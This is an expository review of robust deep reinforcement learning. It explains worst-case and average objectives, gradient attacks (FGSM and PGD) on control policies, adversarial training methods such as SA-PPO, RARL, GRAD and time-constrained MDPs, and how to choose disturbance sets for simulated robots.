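# Generalisation, computational cost and scalability in robust deep reinforcement learning

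## What robust deep reinforcement learning tries to do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the control software of a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such networks play video games and steer simulated bodies very well, but small changes in their conditions can make them fail. Robust deep reinforcement learning tries to train networks that keep working when sensors, motors or surroundings differ from those in training. This matters in practice because engineers usually train agents in simulation, which only imitates the real world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the common name "reality gap"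 for the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and on the real task.

### Policies, returns and values

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An environment step, the usual unit for counting training data, is one action and the environment's response.

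A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards in an episode, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$; with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

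$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

A robust method normally builds on an ordinary learning algorithm, its base learner. Three are especially common:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly from freshly gathered experience and keeps each update small.
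- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and a Q-function together from stored experience, with a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random.

All three maximise return in the environment they train in, the nominal environment. Suppose a simulated robot learns to walk on a dry floor. Pushing off hard covers more ground per step, and as long as the feet grip, the reward doesn't penalise a gait that leaves no margin against slipping. If the friction is then lowered by a third, a foot slides and the torso tips to an angle that hardly ever occurred in training. The network still outputs an action there, but training never corrected that action, and it may well tip the robot further. An image classifier that misreads one photograph can still start afresh on the next, whereas a policy has to continue from the situation its error created.

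Sensor errors can cause a problem similar to the slippery floor in the illustration, and their effect has been measured. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PPO on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker whose observation is 17 numbers. Without errors, their policy earned an average return of about 4,620. Random errors of at most 0.05 in each rescaled number reduced it to 4,480. When an attack procedure chose the errors within the same limit, the return fell to 914.

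### Worst case and average

A disturbance is any change to observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, timing or scene relative to the nominal environment. Before anyone can train against disturbances, someone has to write down which ones count, and that list is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Write $J(\pi,u)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $u$. The worst-case objective is then

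$$\max_\pi \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,u)$$

The goal is to find the policy whose lowest expected return over the set is highest. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for uncertain states, actions, rewards and transitions. The inner minimum describes an adversary, a procedure (sometimes a second learned policy) that picks the most harmful disturbance in the set. Often the adversary is just a systematic way to check how badly things could go, rather than a model of someone with bad intentions.

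The other common objective maximises the average, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}[J(\pi,u)]$, over environments drawn from a distribution $D$, as domain randomisation does.

These two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 100 on a dry floor and 10 on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 70 and 60. If one floor in ten is slippery, the fast gait is better on average, with 91 against 69, but the careful gait is better in the worst case, with 60 against 10. The careful gait has the higher average only if more than 37.5% of floors are slippery. The right choice depends on how harmful a fall is and whether the proportion of slippery floors is known. The worst-case objective doesn't require that proportion, but it is very sensitive to the most extreme conditions in the set. If the set also includes a floor of sheer ice, the best policy may be to stand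 still.

The distributionally robust decision process is a middle course. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over environments from an allowed family, and the policy maximises its average return under the worst such distribution. According to Xu and colleagues, this tends to give less cautious policies because it can use what the engineer knows about likely conditions. They also note that both robust problems are NP-hard for uncertainty sets without special structure, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

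### When only the observations are wrong

Unlike a slippery floor, which changes the dynamics, a faulty sensor changes only what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this second situation. It extends the ordinary model with a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each true state $s$. At every step, the adversary picks some $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$, the policy acts on $\hat{s}$, and the environment moves on from the true $s$. In their example, a car with a GPS error plans a sensible route from its reported position but drives into a wall because that position is wrong.

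Most experiments take $B(s)$ to be an L-infinity norm ball of radius $\epsilon$, the set of all $\hat{s}$ with $\|s-\hat{s}\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. The L-infinity norm of a difference is its largest absolute component, so each number in the observation may change by at most $\epsilon$, and all of them may change at once. If a robot reads a joint angle of 0.30 and a speed of 1.20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the permitted readings form a square, with angles from 0.25 to 0.35 and speeds from 1.15 to 1.25. For Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is one brightness level per pixel. Changes within this limit were enough to lower a DQN policy's score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

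An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the strongest adversary controls what the agent observes, the best policy may have to randomise. In their three-state example, the optimal ordinary policy earns nothing once an adversary shows it the wrong states, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores its observations. Under such an adversary, sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state, and protecting one state means giving up value in another.

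They also proved that a policy's loss to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities, over all states and permitted observations. This bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the return cannot vary by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by about 1% or less. Later methods could still use it because it shows what to penalise in training, namely a policy whose actions change a lot when its observation changes a little.

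### How an adversary finds a harmful disturbance

The cheapest attack takes one step. A neural network is differentiable, so an attacker who has the network's weights can compute how a loss $L$ responds to each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from image classification, moves every input by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\hat{s}=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_s L\right)$$

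In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied this to policies. A policy's inputs have no correct labels, so they treated the action the policy already preferred as correct and changed the input to make that action less likely. DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they also converted its Q-values into probabilities for the attack.

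A linear network shows why such tiny changes can matter. If its weights are $w_i$, the attack shifts its output by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, because the changes to all the inputs push the output in the same direction. Random errors push in both directions and mostly cancel. The Atari policies of Huang and colleagues took four 84-by-84-pixel images as input, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear network with that many inputs and weights of equal size, the attack would move the output about 168 times (the square root of 28,224) as far as a typical random disturbance of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but experiments on them show a similar pattern. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that gradient disturbances on Pong were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise.

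Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It moves a smaller distance $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and returns to the nearest permitted point whenever it has left the ball:

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\left(s^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{s^k} L\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_{B(s)}$ denotes that projection back onto the ball. Because the network is nonlinear, the direction that looked worst at the start may not stay worst, and PGD can change direction between steps while FGSM cannot. PGD requires one gradient computation per step.

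Neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst disturbance, and a weak attack can make a fragile policy look safe. In the Walker2d experiment above, an attack guided by the value estimate left over from training barely hurt the policy, which still scored 4,589. The score fell to 914 when Zhang and colleagues learned a new Q-function for the finished policy and used its gradient to guide the attack.

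### From robust planning to adversarial training

The worst-case objective is older than deep learning. In operations research the transition probabilities of a decision process usually come from historical data, and an optimal policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently worked out how to plan against the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The journal versions followed in 2005, from Iyengar (2005) in *Mathematics of Operations Research* and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The central result is a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

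$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

If the estimated chance of slipping is between 5% and 20%, and slipping is bad, the planner assumes 20%. The equation is valid for rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. For suitable sets of this kind, the method adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", and Iyengar wrote that computation typically increases by a factor of the logarithm of the number of states. Both results assume that a computer can go through the states one by one. A policy that reads camera images has far too many states for that, so this efficiency did not carry over to deep reinforcement learning.

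The modern literature began to grow quickly in 2017 with work on attacks. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games, which they had trained with three algorithms, including DQN. In many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, so small that rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the disturbance, cut performance by half or more. Disturbances computed against one policy also worked, though less strongly, against other policies for the same game, even those trained with a different algorithm, so an attacker does not need the target policy's weights.

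The obvious remedy was adversarial training, which means training the policy while an adversary disturbs it. For image classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem in which an inner search finds the disturbance that maximises the loss and an outer training step changes the weights to reduce it. Using PGD for the inner search, they reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. In the same year, Kos and Song retrained a Pong policy on disturbed inputs and found that it also resisted FGSM disturbances larger and smaller than those used in retraining. Another group introduced RARL that year, which trains a second policy to push the simulated body.

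The early success on Pong did not hold up against stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN with half of its frames under attack. The Pong policy scored 10 without an attack, down from 21, and −21 under ten-step PGD, which was no better than having no defence. PPO trained in a similar way on Walker2d never learned to walk. These results are evidence against only this simple form of adversarial training, because the adversary in the PPO runs used a value estimate that is a poor guide to which observations are harmful. When they instead penalised changes in the policy's actions, as their bound suggests, the Pong policy still scored 21 under the ten-step attack and the Walker2d policy kept about 2,470 of its score of 4,910. Later work, including ATLA, returned to training against an adversary, but used a learned one.

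### Three problems still open

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) surveys attacks and defences and lists the problems that remain unsolved. The first three are generalisation, computational complexity and scalability, followed by explainability, evaluation and hardware security.

On generalisation, they write that most defences fit particular kinds of attack and often fail against new or altered ones, and that many work in controlled experiments but not in real settings. On computation, they point out that adversarial training has to generate many perturbed samples, that robustness is checked repeatedly during training, and that small on-board computers must decide within a very short time. On scalability, they argue that training gets harder and takes more computation as states and actions gain dimensions, and that defences that work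 in a fixed environment often fail in a larger or changing one.

The survey's list is best read as a fair account of what practitioners complain about. All of it is plausible, but the survey offers little evidence for it. The three passages contain citations but no returns, training times or comparisons, and some of the cited work is only distantly related. Wu and colleagues support the claim that defences add to the computational burden by citing a review of safe reinforcement learning in electricity grids. Their table of defences for deep reinforcement learning includes a method tested on CIFAR-10 and other image-classification sets. That method is called "data-centric robust learning" and abbreviated to DRL, which is also the usual abbreviation for deep reinforcement learning. They also write that, to their knowledge, there was no comprehensive review of the subject, although *Challenges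 and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) had provided one five years earlier and Schott and colleagues had published another.

The problems under these separate headings also depend closely on each other. Suppose the engineer of the walking robot worries about payload and motor strength as well as friction, and widens the uncertainty set to match. This makes carry-over (robustness to disturbances that training did not use) more likely, because fewer of the conditions the policy meets in use are new to it. But ten values of friction make ten environments, and ten values each of friction, payload and motor strength make a thousand. For sensor errors, the extra computation comes from the inner loop, the search inside each training update. A ten-step PGD search requires roughly eleven gradient computations where ordinary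 training needs one, though simulator time stays the same. With a fixed amount of computation, an engineer can use a wider set or search a narrow one more thoroughly.

Larger problems make it harder to find the worst case and to prepare for differences between the simulated machine and the real one. An L-infinity ball around Walker2d's 17-number observation has 131,072 corners, and a computer could check them all. Humanoid, a simulated human body, has a 376-number observation, which gives a ball with about $10^{113}$ corners, so the adversary has to rely on gradients and may miss the worst case. More dimensions also leave more ways for the real machine to differ from the simulated one. On Humanoid, the penalty of Zhang and colleagues still raised the return under the strongest attack they tried from 884 to 6,074, and the undisturbed return rose as well. Training took ten million environment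 steps, compared with two million for Walker2d, and the protection was against sensor errors of one fixed size.

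## Choosing which disturbances to train for

An engineer who wants a robust walking robot has to choose the uncertainty set before training starts, which means deciding where the disturbance enters, how large it may be, and whether it may change at every step. A policy trained on too small a set fails in use, while too large a set may make the policy perform poorly even when there is no disturbance.

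### Where the disturbance enters

Observation disturbances represent sensor faults, such as a joint encoder that reads 0.02 radians too high. They are convenient because the engineer only has to change the policy's inputs, not the simulator. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* that most work on robust reinforcement learning concerns observation disturbances, before addressing disturbances to actions.

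Action disturbances alter the policy's commands before they reach the motors. These disturbances represent worn gears, a weak battery or an imprecise controller, and too need no access to the simulated physics. However, an action adversary can only cause motions that the motors can produce. If a robot's legs swing only forwards and backwards, disturbing its commands cannot reproduce a shove from the side.

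Dynamics disturbances change the body or its surroundings, such as the payload, floor friction or motor strength. Training on them is the most direct way to prepare for the reality gap, and the engineer can often find the plausible range on a data sheet, but it requires a simulator with adjustable parameters. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lists traction, tyre pressure, humidity, vehicle mass and road conditions as factors that change over time for a car, even if training takes place on the real vehicle.

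Latency comes from slow cameras, wireless links and busy on-board computers. A legged robot that makes 50 decisions a second with a delay of 40 milliseconds acts on an observation that is two steps old. A fixed limit on sensor error represents this delay poorly, because the delay causes no error while a leg is still and a large error while it swings. Simulating the delay is easy, since the program only has to hold each observation back for a few steps.

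Scene disturbances matter for policies that use cameras. They include new lighting, unfamiliar objects and a camera knocked out of position. A limit on how much each pixel can change excludes most of them, because even a slight turn of the camera changes many pixels a lot.

Reward disturbances can do harm only while a policy is learning, because a trained policy doesn't use the reward to choose actions. For instance, a faulty detector might signal during training that a robot has reached its goal when it hasn't. Reward disturbances are worth training for if a sensor or a person supplies the reward, but not if a simulator computes it exactly.

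### How large the set should be

Ideally, the limit on a disturbance's size comes from measurements. If an encoder's error stayed within 0.02 radians in 999 of 1,000 logged readings, 0.02 is a defensible limit. Benchmark experiments mostly use conventional limits instead. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows errors of 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses the "commonly adopted values" for each task. Shared limits make papers comparable, but a good score under them is no evidence that the policy can cope with a particular sensor.

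The cost of a set that is too large is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose the robot can walk in three ways, with these returns:

| Gait | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Film of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Shuffling | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the set contains only the normal and the slippery floor, the careful gait is best under the worst-case objective. The fast gait is best under the average-case objective as long as the probability $p$ of a slippery floor is below 2/7, where the fast gait's average score, $100-80p$, equals the careful gait's, $80-10p$. If one floor in twenty is slippery, the careful gait scores 16.5 less on average than the fast one.

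Now suppose the engineer adds the film of oil as a precaution. The worst return of the careful gait drops to 10, so the shuffling gait, whose worst return is 40, becomes the best choice. On a normal floor, the robot now earns half of what it would with the careful gait, and if it never meets oil, it gains nothing from the change. A policy is over-conservative when it gives up return in conditions that do occur to guard against conditions that don't, or that are too rare to justify the loss.

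A set can be too large even when the range of each parameter is right. If payload, friction and motor strength can each take any value in their range, whatever the values of the other two, the set includes the combination where all three are at their worst. If each is near its worst value 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be near their worst together in only one case in 8,000, yet a worst-case method may train mainly for that combination.

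### Two ways to disturb an action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor avoid listing parameters at all. They describe the adversary's power by a single number, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and give two definitions of what it means. In the probabilistic action-robust decision process, the adversary takes over completely at random moments:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{mix}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a|s)$$

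Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's. In the noisy action-robust decision process, the adversary instead has a share in every action. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary $\bar a$, the motor receives

$$\hat a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

For a motor whose torque runs from −1 to 1, with $\alpha=0.1$, the two definitions give different torques when the agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1. Under the probabilistic definition, the motor delivers 0.5 in nine steps out of ten, on average, and −1 in the tenth. Under the noisy definition, it delivers 0.35 every time. The average torque is the same, but the policy must cope with occasional jolts under the probabilistic definition and a steady loss of torque under the noisy one. Tessler and colleagues therefore connect the probabilistic definition with sudden pushes and the noisy one with constant forces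 or a wrong estimate of the robot's mass, since extra weight acts much like a force against the motion.

The probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action per state, because only one of the two players controls any given step and the agent has no reason to hide its choice. In the noisy version, both players' choices combine in the same step, so the best policy may have to randomise to keep the adversary from anticipating it. The probabilistic definition is also a special case of the robust decision process from operations research, with an uncertainty set determined by $\alpha$. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to sets that limit total variation distance, the largest amount by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any event.

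Tessler and colleagues added an adversary network to DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and a Q-function from stored experience. They trained on Hopper with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, then tested the policies without an adversary on body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could alter the result radically. With $\alpha=0.1$, both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other simulated tasks, even in the undisturbed environment.

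The better undisturbed returns seem to come partly from exploration and from the regularising effect of the learning rule, so they don't show that protection has no drawbacks. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's interference also made the agent explore, and on Hopper this version beat DDPG without any of the usual exploration noise. When the experimenters kept the adversary in the learning rule but removed it from data collection, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of its gain. On InvertedPendulum, where the policy has to balance a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. The experimenters suggest that settings tuned on Hopper didn't suit the task, or that the adversary was strong enough to prevent the agent from learning to balance.

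### Whether the disturbance may change at every step

Most adversaries choose each step's disturbance independently of earlier ones, which can be unrealistic for physical parameters. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with uncertain mass and rod length. An adversary that chooses independently can make the pendulum heavy while the motor lifts it and light a moment later. A real rod may wear or stretch, but only slowly. Theorists make the same independence assumption for convenience when they treat uncertainty sets as rectangular.

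Wind is a similar case. A free adversary can blow hard from the south-east at one step and from the north-west at the next, while real wind mostly keeps its direction. Liang and colleagues call a disturbance temporally coupled if it obeys two limits, one on its size and one on its change between steps:

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

Here $p_t$ is the error the adversary adds to an observation or action at step $t$. In most of their experiments $\bar\epsilon$ is $\epsilon/5$, so the error needs ten steps, rather than one, to go from one extreme to the other. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect.

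Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of agent policies and a collection of adversaries. In each round, it tabulates how every agent performs against every adversary and uses the table to compute an equilibrium, a mixture on each side that neither side could improve by switching to another member of its collection. It then trains a new agent against the adversary mixture and a new adversary against the agent mixture, and adds both to the collections. They proved that this process approaches an equilibrium of the full game when episodes have limited length and there are finitely many actions. The proof doesn't cover their test tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) because these have continuous actions.

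They trained each configuration ten times, attacked the finished policies with newly trained adversaries, and reported the run with the median robust performance. They found that GRAD withstood both coupled and uncoupled attacks better than earlier methods. WocaR-RL trains a policy on an estimate of its worst-case value. Its agent stayed fairly stable under uncoupled attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones, since a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes.

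They also found that the additional limit can make a learned attack stronger. A free adversary may use every coupled attack too, so an ideal free adversary would do at least as much harm as a coupled one. When a trained free adversary does less harm, its training has settled on a disturbance that is not the worst available, and the narrower search has found a more harmful one.

Zouitine and colleagues apply a similar limit to the physics parameters. Their time-constrained decision process requires $\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$, where $\psi_t$ is the vector of parameters at step $t$. Future states depend on both the current state and the current parameters, so the best policy needs both as input. They trained three versions of the policy: one that receives the state and the parameters, one that receives the state along with the previous state and action, and one that receives only the state.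 Their convergence proof covers only the first version, and a real robot often can't measure the parameters it requires.

The experimenters used TD3, a refinement of DDPG, as the base learner. They varied three parameters per task, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and set $L$ to 0.001, so a parameter needs about a thousand steps to cross its range. They compared the results with those of RARL and M2TD3, which train against an adversary free to change the parameters at every step. The table gives averages over the five tasks that Liang and colleagues used, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. For the columns with fixed parameters, the experimenters tried 1,000 combinations.

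| Training method | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Time-constrained RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| The same, with parameters visible | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

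Slowing the adversary nearly tripled M2TD3's score, both under slow changes and on average, but did not change its overall worst case with fixed parameters. RARL with a free adversary scored below plain TD3 in two columns, so training against an adversary with too much freedom can give worse results than training without one.

There are reasons to be cautious about the table. The attack in the first column changed parameters at exactly the speed used in time-constrained training, which favours those methods, although they also did better than the others in a further test with random changes up to 100 times faster. The paper also states that time-constrained training outperformed domain randomisation, but in the first column time-constrained RARL only matches domain randomisation, which needs no adversary. Despite the 1.02 in the middle column, time-constrained M2TD3 failed on Ant, where it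 scored −0.06, no better than TD3. With the parameters visible, the worst case for fixed parameters fell to 0.39, possibly because parameters that move so slowly seldom reached the corners of their range in training.

How fast the adversary should be allowed to change a disturbance depends on the type of disturbance. Payload usually stays fixed for an episode, wear and temperature change gradually, and a shove or a step from tarmac onto ice is sudden. A slow adversary would be the wrong choice for sudden events, which the probabilistic definition of Tessler and colleagues matches better.

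### Does robustness have to cost nominal performance?

In the gait example, protecting the robot against the slippery floor lowers its return on the normal floor by 20, because it must use the same gait on both. If it could tell the floors apart, it would walk fast on the normal floor and carefully on the slippery one, for returns of 100 and 70. Researchers disagree about whether sensor errors force a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues showed that when an adversary controls the observations, there may be no single policy that is best in every state, and later methods often balanced robustness against nominal return.

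Li and colleagues argue that the two goals need not conflict. They keep the decision process of Zhang and colleagues but restrict the adversary. It may show the policy a false state only if the best action there is also the best action in the true state:

$$B^*(s)=\{\hat s\in B(s):\ a^*(\hat s)=a^*(s)\}$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest value of $Q^*$ in state $s$, and $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best policy in the undisturbed environment. A 2024 conference version of the work called this restriction a consistency assumption. Under it, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, because the best action for the observed state is also the best action for the true state, so the adversary cannot lower the return. The conclusion is thus very close to the assumption, and the argument depends on how often real sensor errors satisfy that assumption.

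They argue that exceptions are rare. If there are finitely many actions and $Q^*$ is continuous, exceptions can occur only within $\epsilon$ of a tie, a state where two actions are equally good. They estimate that the volume of the exceptional states is on the order of $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state, so it is very small when $d$ is large.

However, their proof of that figure requires a finite number of tie states, which is unrealistic in two or more dimensions. If "left" is best in one part of a square and "right" in another, the ties between them must form at least a curve, because isolated points cannot separate two regions. In a square with sides of length 1, a straight boundary across the middle and $\epsilon=0.05$, the states within $\epsilon$ of the boundary fill 10% of the square, whereas those within $\epsilon$ of a single tie point would fill only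 1%. In 17 dimensions, the states near the boundary still fill 10% of the volume, but those near the point fill a fraction of only about $10^{-17}$. Volume also does not measure how often a policy visits a state. A policy that balances a pole by pushing left or right probably spends most of its time near the boundary between the two.

In defence of the argument, a wrong action loses little value when both actions are worth almost the same. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states, one wrong action reduces the value by at most $2K\epsilon$. Even if the adversary causes a mistake at every step, the total loss is at most $2K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $200K\epsilon$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The conflict can therefore be slight when errors are small and the task is smooth, even where the assumption fails.

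The assumption that neighbouring states share the same best action is harder to defend when actions are continuous. The best torque for a knee usually changes whenever its angle does, so few neighbouring states have exactly the same best action, and $B^*(s)$ contains little more than the true state. The assumption is most plausible for Atari games at $\epsilon=1/255$, where the disturbed picture still shows the ball and the paddles in the same places. The proofs also assume finitely many actions, although half of the experiments use continuous ones.

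Ordinary training produces fragile policies even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average error of its Q-values, which can be small even when the network is badly wrong in narrow regions. These regions can lie close to almost every state, and an adversary will find them. Li and colleagues therefore train on an approximation of the largest error (the "infinity measurement error" of the title), with extra weight on the samples where the worst permitted observation gives the largest error. On the Atari game RoadRunner, DQN trained on the average error scored 43,795 undisturbed and 0 under attack, while their version scored 49,500 undisturbed and 48,230 under attack.

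The results are mixed for continuous actions. Each cell in the table below gives the undisturbed return, followed by the worst return across six kinds of attack. The middle column shows results for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises changes in the policy's actions.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Penalty on action changes | Largest-error training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
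| Walker2d | 4,622 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

With settings chosen separately for each task, largest-error training did not lower the undisturbed return on three tasks and lowered it by about 6.5% on Ant. On Walker2d, changing one coefficient from 100 to 10 or 1,000 lowered the undisturbed return to 3,247 or 3,400, well below ordinary PPO. Training may therefore miss a policy that is both strong and robust even if one exists. Nie and colleagues, who study action disturbances, observed a related difficulty. They train a policy on a weighted mixture of nominal and worst-case return, and the gradients of the two returns sometimes point in opposing directions. When this happens, their program removes the opposing part from each gradient.

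The evidence suggests that agents can become robust to small sensor errors with little or no loss of performance, provided that the settings suit the task. This argument doesn't extend to disturbances of the dynamics, because a disturbance such as a slippery floor changes which action is actually best, and a sensor error does not.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

The clearest sign that the disturbance set is too large is a policy that never learns the task, as may have happened on InvertedPendulum. A milder sign is an undisturbed return well below the base learner's after equal training. But the training method can also be the cause. In Li and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, at the same limit of 0.05, their own method reached an undisturbed return of 4,755, while RADIAL-PPO, which trains on computed bounds on the network's outputs, reached only 2,531. To separate the two causes, the engineer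 can keep the method and train again with half the limit. If the undisturbed return recovers and the smaller set still covers the logged faults, the original set was too large.

A policy trained on too small a set of disturbances often fails just outside that set. On RoadRunner, a policy trained with one version of Zhang and colleagues' method for pixel errors of 1/255 scored 20,482 under attacks of that size and 0 under attacks of 3/255. An engineer who knows the sensor error only to within a factor of three should not rely on such a policy. Testing at two or three times the training limit can reveal the problem and takes little computation compared with training.

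It also helps to look at what the adversary does. If it flips the payload between its extremes at successive steps, the set needs a limit on how fast the payload can change, and if it always stays in a corner that no log has ever recorded, that corner needs to be smaller. It is also useful to compare the policy with one trained by domain randomisation over the same ranges. In the experiments of Zouitine and colleagues, domain randomisation beat M2TD3 under the worst slow changes, by 1.47 to 1.00. When a policy trained for the worst case loses a worst-case test to one trained on random conditions, the adversary probably had unrealistic freedom, or training left it too weak.

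## What training against an adversary costs

Once an engineer has chosen a disturbance set, the training program has to keep searching it for harmful disturbances as long as the policy is learning. Every update changes the policy, so a sensor error that harmed an earlier version's performance may no longer do so, and a different error may harm it instead. Some methods search by computing gradients through the policy, which takes processor time. Others train a second network as the adversary, which also takes environment steps.

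### SA-PPO: a penalty with a search inside

SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO) is ordinary PPO with the penalty on action changes that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each state $s$ the penalty is

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here $B(s)$ is again the set of permitted observations, and $D$ measures how far apart two action distributions are, commonly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a false observation shifts the mean by $m$, this divergence equals $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.2$, a shift of 0.1 gives 0.125 and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.5, so the penalty falls mainly on large changes.

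One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy in the undisturbed simulator and store a batch of states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state.
3. For each state in a small part of the batch, start at a random point in $B(s)$ and take $K$ projected gradient steps that increase $D$.
4. Multiply the resulting $D$ by a weight $\kappa$, add it to PPO's loss, and update the policy once.
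5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the program has gone through the batch several times, then return to step 1.

Step 3 is the inner loop. The search has to start at a random point because $D$ has its minimum, zero, at the true state, so the gradient there is also zero. The search needs no extra environment steps, but the training data never include what happens after the policy acts on a false reading.

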